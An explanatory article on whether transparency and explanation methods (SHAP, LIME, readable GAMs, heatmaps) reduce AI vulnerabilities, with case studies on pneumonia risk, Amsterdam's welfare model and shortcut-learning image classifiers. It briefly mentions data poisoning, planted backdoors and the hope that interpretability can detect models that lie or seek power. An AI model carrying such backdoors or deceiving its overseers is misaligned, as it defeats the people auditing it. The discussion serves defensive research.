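# Transparency and explainability as mitigations for AI vulnerabilities

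## Why explanations are expected to reduce AI vulnerabilities

Transparency in artificial intelligence means access to facts about a system, including its code and parameters, how its developers built and tested it, or how it reaches its outputs. An explanation is narrower in scope. It is an account a person can follow of why a system gave an output or how it works in general. People want both for many reasons, including fairness to those a system judges. Policy makers, engineers and researchers also expect that a system whose workings they can see will suffer less from faults such as bias, planted behaviours and leaks of private data.

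Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) put this expectation in its strongest form in *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They stated that a sound explanation "guarantees" that the correlations an algorithm has drawn from its data are causal relations "and not spurious relationships". Ordinary training does not make this distinction. A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer, and it picks up whatever patterns predict the right answer in those examples, whether they reflect how the world works or are accidents of how the data was collected.

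Hamon and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency in their 2020 JRC report. At the level of implementation, people know the operations the model performs and the values of its parameters. At the level of specifications, they also know what led to that implementation: the task, the training data, the training procedure and the measured performance, ideally in enough detail to rebuild the model from scratch. At the level of interpretability, people understand the mechanism, including the reason behind an output, and can show that the system does what its designers specified. Publishing a large neural network in full reveals its implementation, but nobody can tell from billions of parameter values why the network refused a loan. The report's assessment was that AI systems in general did not reach interpretability.

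Vulnerability differs from poor performance. A model performs poorly if it fails under conditions people would consider normal, and ordinary testing usually reveals this. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes an otherwise well-performing system fail under particular conditions. Such failures can be accidental. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software variously classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. The system was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crossing.

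The failure can also come from an attack, and here the JRC authors list three openings:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false examples into the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present;
- adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly and on purpose so that the model gets them wrong;
- model flaws, weaknesses in the mathematics of learning that an attacker can exploit.

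A model may also memorise its training data and reveal it, which is a data protection risk. In one attack, researchers recovered credit card numbers from a model built to complete text. Another vulnerability is reliance on spurious relationships, where a model uses a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with that answer.

The best argument for explanations is that they can expose faults, many of which accuracy scores do not reveal. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection it was trained on, so a shortcut works as well in testing as it did in training. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This would be very hard to notice from the raw data and predictions alone, but a list of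 the factors behind each prediction would include the patient number.

That argument supports a weaker claim than the JRC's, which depends on what "sound" means. If a sound explanation is one that describes the model truthfully, it doesn't guarantee that the relations it describes are causal. A truthful explanation of a model that relies on patient numbers will simply show that reliance. If "sound" means that the relations in the explanation are causal, the JRC's claim is true by definition, and somebody still has to establish the causes by other means. An explanation can at most reveal a shortcut so that a person can object to it. Hamon and colleagues themselves caution that most interpretability methods are statistical tools, subject to uncertainty and error, and that people should analyse the results instead of taking them as true statements, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee.

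ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, makes the claim more cautiously. Its report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) lists a lack of explainability among the vulnerabilities behind failures and malfunctions, and includes "Build explainable models" among its 37 security controls. But ENISA warns in that entry that decisions which are easier to understand can also be easier to attack with adversarial examples. Another control is to reduce the information available about a model, so developers who follow ENISA's advice have to balance explaining a model against limiting what they disclose about it.

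In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made an argument similar to the JRC's about language models, the systems behind chatbots. He attributed many of the risks of generative AI to its opacity and hoped for a kind of brain scan that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value, and a researcher who had once held a similar view disputed the prospect of reliable detection in a reply, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. The effort has grown nonetheless, and every company at the frontier of AI now has a team that tries to work out what its own models are doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and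 colleagues (2026) surveyed whether such understanding makes models safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that tests of behaviour handle badly.

### Kinds of explanation

Inherently interpretable models need no separate explanation because they are simple enough for people to read directly. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a sum of a few weighted factors. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Developers often choose complex models because they expect them to be more accurate, though researchers dispute how often they are. A model that nobody can read directly needs a separate method to explain it, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation.

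Post-hoc explanations introduce a new problem because they may not match how the model works. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its reasons will sound right because it has learned how people give reasons, but they need not reflect how the other model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Researchers also have no settled way to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, and the results vary between tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding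 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. The JRC authors invent a university that allocates scholarships by algorithm and turns down a student whose average mark is 12.6. One of the counterfactuals is that the student would have succeeded with an average above 14. Another involves the average physics mark of the student's class, which would have had to be lower. The student can work towards a higher average but can do nothing about the class, so the explanation also exposes a rule that the university may not want to defend. (European law gives people certain rights to an explanation of automated decisions, and counterfactuals are one way to meet them.)

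Documentation can help readers predict where a system will have problems, even though it does not explain why the model gave a particular output. Hamon and colleagues describe a template for documenting training data, with seven headings that range from the motive for collecting the data to its maintenance, and a similar template for models that includes technical details and performance measures. A reader may learn from such a document that the training data covered only men between 50 and 80, for example, and can then expect the model to have trouble with everyone else.

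Language models offer a kind of explanation that older systems did not. Many of them work through the problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is easy to read and requires no special tools. But it is also an output of the model it is meant to explain, and it can be fluent and persuasive while leaving out the computations that led to the answer.

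Researchers can inspect a model's internals rather than rely on its own account. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, and researchers try to work out what their activity represents. Amodei recounts that when Anthropic's researchers first looked inside language models, they found that most neurons mixed many unrelated words and concepts. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components, each of which may match a recognisable concept. They found more than 30 million components in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a component and check whether the output changes to match the concept it seems to represent. They can also trace how components activate one another. When a user asks for the capital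 of the state that contains Dallas, a component for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin.

This kind of method is called white-box because it uses a model's internals, while a black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. An auditor who can query a company's system but has no copy of it can therefore run only black-box methods.

### How feature attribution works

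Feature attribution, the most common kind of post-hoc explanation in the cases that follow, gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. These parts, called features, may be income and age in a loan application, words in a text or patches in an image. Often a feature matters more, or only matters at all, when another is present, which makes it less obvious how to divide the credit than if each feature had a fixed effect.

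Game theorists had already met this problem in the form of players who earn a payoff together. Their solution, the Shapley value, is to let the features join one at a time, note how much the output changes as each one joins, and average the changes over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that does not include feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are available. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

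Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. Adding A first raises the output from 10 to 30, a change of 20. Adding A after B raises it from 20 to 60, a change of 40. A's score is the average of these two changes, 30. Adding B raises the output by 10 if B is added first and by 30 if it is added after A, so B's score is 20. The starting value and the two scores add up to the full output (10 + 30 + 20 = 60).

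Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up scores in this way, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output. An absent feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. This is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to scores from an arbitrary method, but they do not fully describe the model. In the example, A alone adds 20, B alone adds 10, and a further 20 appears only when both are present. The Shapley values split that 20 evenly between A and B, so they do not show that it comes from an interaction. A second model with outputs of 10, 40, 30 and 60, in which the features do not interact, would receive the same scores. Correct scores can therefore fail to reveal a fault that lies in a combination of features.

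SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee built on Shapley values, relies on approximations in practice. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP uses the model's average output given the features that are present. To make this easier to compute, users often treat the features as independent, so the average may include people who do not exist, such as a five-year-old with a pension. The number of possible groups of features also doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at twenty features, so practical versions work from samples.

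LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one input. It removes parts of the input at random, such as words from an email, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to these outputs, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights serve as the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour only near that input, and if the model is highly irregular even there, there may be no simple sum that matches it accurately. In a test on models simple enough for the researchers to know which features the models used, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

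### From an explanation to a repair

No explanation repairs anything by itself. For an explanation to reduce a vulnerability, five steps have to succeed:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The fault shows in it.
3. Someone recognises the fault.
4. That person can and does act.
5. The action removes the fault without creating another.

In a hypothetical case, a water company trains a model to rank its pipes by their risk of bursting. Staff at one depot used to fill in form R7 whenever a pipe burst, and the form number stayed in the training records. The model relies on R7 to identify dangerous pipes at that depot and gives little weight to age. It is highly accurate on old records, but a pipe that has not yet burst has no R7, so in use the model ranks the depot's oldest pipes as safe.

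Suppose the company asks for explanations. An unfaithful method may attribute the model's output to the age of the pipe, because old pipes and R7 forms tended to occur together. The engineers see a sensible reason, trust the model more than before and don't remove the shortcut. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if they look only at pipes from other depots, which never used the form. Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and wrote a procedure that picks a small but varied set of cases for people to inspect, but a backdoor's trigger may not occur in any of the cases available to it. In a paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight among its "wrong assumptions". It says that explanation tools tend to clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual ones, where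 oversight matters most.

Even if R7 is at the top of the list, a scheduler who has never seen the form and thinks R7 is a type of pipe will not recognise the fault. The explanation may even do harm by encouraging overreliance, where people accept a system's output when it is wrong. The EDPS paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a model. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. The JRC has since grown more cautious about human checks in general. Its researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on discrimination with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and the centre presented the work as a case for not relying on human checks alone.

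Even an engineer who recognises the form number may be unable to fix the model if the company bought it from a supplier and has no right to retrain it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, notes that dependence on proprietary models can make it impossible to trace a fault beyond a single company. Managers may also prevent staff from acting. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the formal power to override it. EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of guidance on when to intervene, and that managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides.

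Finally, suppose the supplier agrees to delete the form number and retrains the model. The staff had entered an inspection date whenever they used the form, so the new model relies on the date instead. The depot's old pipes are still at the bottom of the list, even though every earlier step succeeded.

One way to test explanations is to measure only whether they help people fix problems. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a benchmark that does this for agents that learn by trial and error. Experimenters give a developer a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, ask for a repair, and measure how well the repaired agent performs. This test is more demanding than asking people whether they found an explanation helpful, but it is still easier than real life, where a developer often doesn't know that anything is broken.

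Explanations can expose flaws that accuracy tests miss, as Ribeiro and colleagues showed with a text classifier. They trained it to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in a collection of old online discussions, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-back messages. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, barely better than chance. When the researchers removed many such words by hand, accuracy dropped to 88.6% on the held-back messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two versions by their accuracy on held-back messages would therefore have favoured the one that did worse on the web pages.

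The researchers then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to read explanations of the worse classifier and mark words for deletion. After each round they retrained the classifier and showed new explanations to new people. Repetition mattered because, once the headers were gone, the classifier used another shortcut, the names of people who posted often. Accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds, which took just under eleven minutes of human work for each finished classifier. The conditions were favourable because the workers had permission to change the model and the fault consisted of whole words that anyone could see had nothing to do with religion.

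## Models readable by design: pneumonia risk and welfare fraud

A model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it, so the first of the five steps is automatic, but the other four are not. A model for hospital patients and a model for welfare applicants were both directly readable, but reading the hospital model helped far more.

### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

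*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and often safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. Another method produced if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

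The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The data covered the patients' histories, examinations and test results but not the care they received. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) treats that care as a missing feature. If developers added it to the data and retrained, the new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This fix is awkward for a model meant to advise on admission, because nobody knows at that point what care the patient will get.

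A hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had made them look safe. The researchers were certain that the neural networks, trained on the same kind of records, had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home as well.

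The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight. It was less accurate than the neural network, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86 on one of the project's datasets. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

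### How to read a generalised additive model

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the scores:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so *E*[*y*] is the probability of death. The function *g* converts that probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The baseline is β₀, and *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, whereas a GAM's curve for age can stay flat until 50 and then climb.

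A sum of separate curves cannot represent an effect that appears only when two features are combined. A GA²M therefore adds terms for a few pairs of features, and people can view each pair term as a heat map. In the earlier example of features A and B, a pair term could separately show the 20 points that appear only when both are present. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 features and ten pairs.

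The version in common use today, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves out of small decision trees. The algorithm fits a tree to the model's remaining errors using age alone, adds it to the age curve, does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. Because each of these trees uses only one feature, the age trees add up to a curve for age. The algorithm repeats the process on resampled versions of the data and averages the results, and the curve is uncertain where those results differ.

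The age curve in the pneumonia model contributes −0.27 for patients under 50, 0 at about 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The baseline is about −2.197, the log odds of a 10% risk. If an 86-year-old's other scores add up to zero, the total is −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, and the risk of death is 1/(1 + e^1.847), or 13.6%. For a 40-year-old whose other scores also add up to zero, the total is −2.467 and the risk is 7.8%.

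Asthma works the same way, except that its graph has only two values. If having asthma scores −0.2, the 86-year-old's risk drops from 13.6% to 11.4%. A doctor can notice this without doing the arithmetic, because the graph puts asthma below the zero line, among the factors the model treats as protective.

Caruana and colleagues also reported AUC figures for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees combine too many decision trees for a person to read.

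| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which puts them roughly level with the GA²M. So making the model readable sacrificed almost no performance here, although the method's developers reported these results themselves.

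The readmission model is much harder to read as a whole because it has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. The researchers therefore looked at one patient at a time, examining the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. Each term's graph is as clear as those in the pneumonia model, but a faulty term can go unnoticed until someone looks at its graph.

### Removing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues proposed that an expert either delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not raise or lower predictions overall, because each graph averages zero across the training patients. The remaining graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got care early.

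In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe a tool for making such edits by hand on screen. Working with a physician, they used it on the pneumonia model to set the effect of asthma to zero and to remove a sudden drop in predicted risk after age 100, which had made centenarians look about as safe as people 30 years younger. The second edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now predicted death for two of them who had survived. The tool also showed that this edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer.

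A small loss of accuracy on held-back records doesn't count against an edit like this, because asthmatics in those records did survive more often. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, but wrong for deciding on treatment. Because the old records reflect the usual care, they also can't confirm that the edit is correct. Wang and colleagues set the effect of asthma to zero as a cautious choice, accepted that the true effect might be positive, and called for further experiments.

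Caruana advises keeping suspect features in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards. If the asthma column were deleted before training, wheezing could stand in for asthma, as the inspection date did for form R7. If the model spreads the effect over five related features, each of their graphs may be off by too little for any doctor to object.

This helps, but it may not be enough. An EBM cycles through the features during training, so it tends to spread an effect across features that overlap. Even when asthma has its own graph, the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease may include part of the benefit of intensive care, and deleting the asthma graph would not remove that part.

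*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the training method can affect whether a model appears to use race. Chang, Tan and colleagues trained an ordinary EBM and a variant that always picks the most informative feature next, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Overall prediction loss differed by less than 0.5%, but the ordinary EBM showed a clear effect of race and the variant showed almost none. The paper warns that a model of the second type can absorb racial bias through correlated features such as zip code, so someone who read only the variant might conclude that race played no part. This can happen without any intent to deceive, though developers can also build models to look fair on purpose.

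Chang and colleagues then removed race from the ordinary EBM. Its loss rose by 0.1% overall and by 6% for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them. A census dataset of 32,561 people offers better evidence. When the researchers removed sex from a model that predicts high incomes, the loss rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Hiding a sensitive feature from a model can make its predictions worse for the people this was meant to protect.

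Experts may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that rated applicants with no debt as slightly worse risks than applicants with a little debt. Five of them found this plausible, reasoning that people who have never borrowed have no practice repaying. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another would not change the scores without asking finance experts. Wang and colleagues warn that their editing tool cannot stop someone from adding bias to a model.

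Edits are easier to justify when physics gives the right answer. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) concerns ground that slides sideways in an earthquake. After training, it corrects the curves of features whose physics is well understood, without retraining the whole model. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) does something similar for a model that finds overshooting tops, the domes of cloud above strong thunderstorms, in satellite images. An editor can change part of a curve without changing the rest, which isn't possible in a linear regression because each feature has only one weight. However, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that experts may be unable to justify what an EBM has learned, even though they can read it.

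### Rudin's argument, and the person who has to notice

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, generalized this approach, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explanations of unreadable ones. The first argument is that post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the model. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

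Even if an explanation's outputs matched the model's perfectly, it could still misdescribe how the model reached them. For example, suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An explanation could reproduce its predictions quite accurately by citing the defendant's race, which the model never used.

Rudin also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. Images are harder, and their shortcuts need other methods. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS, with more than 130 factors, to help decide on bail and parole. Rudin compares it with a one-sentence model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two have similar error rates on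 the Broward County data. A defendant's lawyer can check the short model by hand, and can also ask why a court should count the defendant's sex. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version of the proposal would require companies selling black boxes to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Rudin admits that readable models take more expert time and computation to build, that companies will struggle to charge for a model made of three rules, and that too broad a mandate could drive industry away from useful work.

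The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy. They are weaker evidence that readable models are safer in practice, because the asthma graph would startle almost any doctor. Other faults are less obvious, so the safety benefit also depends on how well people notice errors in a model they can read.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with flats in New York. In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated prices, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and some only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights, including the one for bathrooms, stayed closer to this bad estimate than people who could not. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices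 had the same result.

In the last of the four experiments, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the flat's odd layout, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from the flat. The participants were laypeople judging one flat after another, whereas Caruana's doctors could examine a whole model and argue about it. The finding therefore applies more to ward staff and caseworkers who use a readable model every day than to the experts who review it beforehand.

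### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers check every application for welfare and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The city had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had been part of a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the Smart Check project, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated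 together.

Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's earlier model had used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

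The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the experiment. The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, and responded to its comments by using fewer variables and dropping age. The council still opposed the experiment and asked the city to end it in March 2022, arguing that the algorithm was out of proportion to the problem because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the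 city continued.

The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year, and its experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by group and calculated four measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
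| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the fourth. An imperfect model cannot equalise all four between the groups if one group's applications deserve investigation more often than the other's. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

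On that measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. After retraining, the gaps by nationality almost closed. The bias against men remained, since the city had not tried to correct it. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and that gap grew.

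In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August; the city says April to July.) Smart Check was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

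Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the threshold. A model trained on data where more than half the cases deserved investigation will probably score ordinary applicants too high, and the city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, because a pilot of this size contains a limited number of wrongful flags in each group.

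The project's manager wanted to test for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose biases the city had measured.

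The investigation also shows a way to audit a public model without handing over personal data. European law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received totals for eight demographic groupings. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's results. The city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, so some of the investigation's figures differ slightly from those in the city's bias report.

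### Which faults reading could find

The asthma fault was in one term, whose direction contradicted what doctors know. Smart Check had no such term. Its curves show how much an applicant's assets add to the score, but nationality was not among the 15 features, and no curve shows how assets differ between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants or how often investigators find nothing. To learn whom the model wrongly flags, someone has to combine its scores with the applicants' groups and the results of proper checks. Reviewers used the list of features to remove age and postal codes, but the first model was still biased.

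The same difference affected how each model could be repaired. A physician could change the asthma score in the pneumonia model and see exactly which predictions moved. Amsterdam's welfare fraud model had no single curve to correct, so the city altered the training data, and a change meant to help one group made things worse for parents.

But comparing error rates would probably have missed the asthma fault, because the model's predictions for asthmatics matched the old records. Finding the fault took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. Otherwise it would have emerged only after the model was in use and patients sent home began to die.

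Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register states that Smart Check's algorithm makes clear which data led to a flag, and that it treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. An EBM's structure alone can support the first claim. The second depended on tests from before the pilot. The entry still included it in September 2025, nearly two years after the city stopped the project because of bias.

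Smart Check flagged too many people, and anyone with two figures could have predicted this without the curves or the error rates. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people.

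## Image classifiers that rely on the wrong cue

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which mean little individually, so its developers can't remove a feature from a list as Amsterdam's designers could with age or postal codes. The classifier is also usually a neural network, whose workings nobody can read directly. To find out what such a network relies on, researchers mostly use heatmaps, which are feature attributions that colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. They hope to catch shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a spurious cue and fails when that cue is missing or misleading.

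### Two faults that heatmaps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately in photographs held back from training. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source.

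About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the competitors noticed the tags for many years. Researchers call a model that relies on such a cue a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was watching its trainer's reactions.

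The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*. If a neuron has a relevance of 9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 6 and 3. Each neuron passes on all of its relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

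The second case is the detection of COVID-19 from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many developers had taken all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from another. In such a dataset, any systematic difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly. The researchers rebuilt a typical network, training it on 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, none showing COVID-19, and 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific papers and websites. They trained other networks on images that all came from one region of Spain, expecting fewer such differences.

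Each network did almost perfectly on held-out images from its own dataset and much worse on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing in the first case and more than half in the second. Simpler models did no better.

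The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image edges, arrows, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To check that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between the X-rays of an infected patient and an uninfected patient. The uninfected patient's log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The infected patient's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

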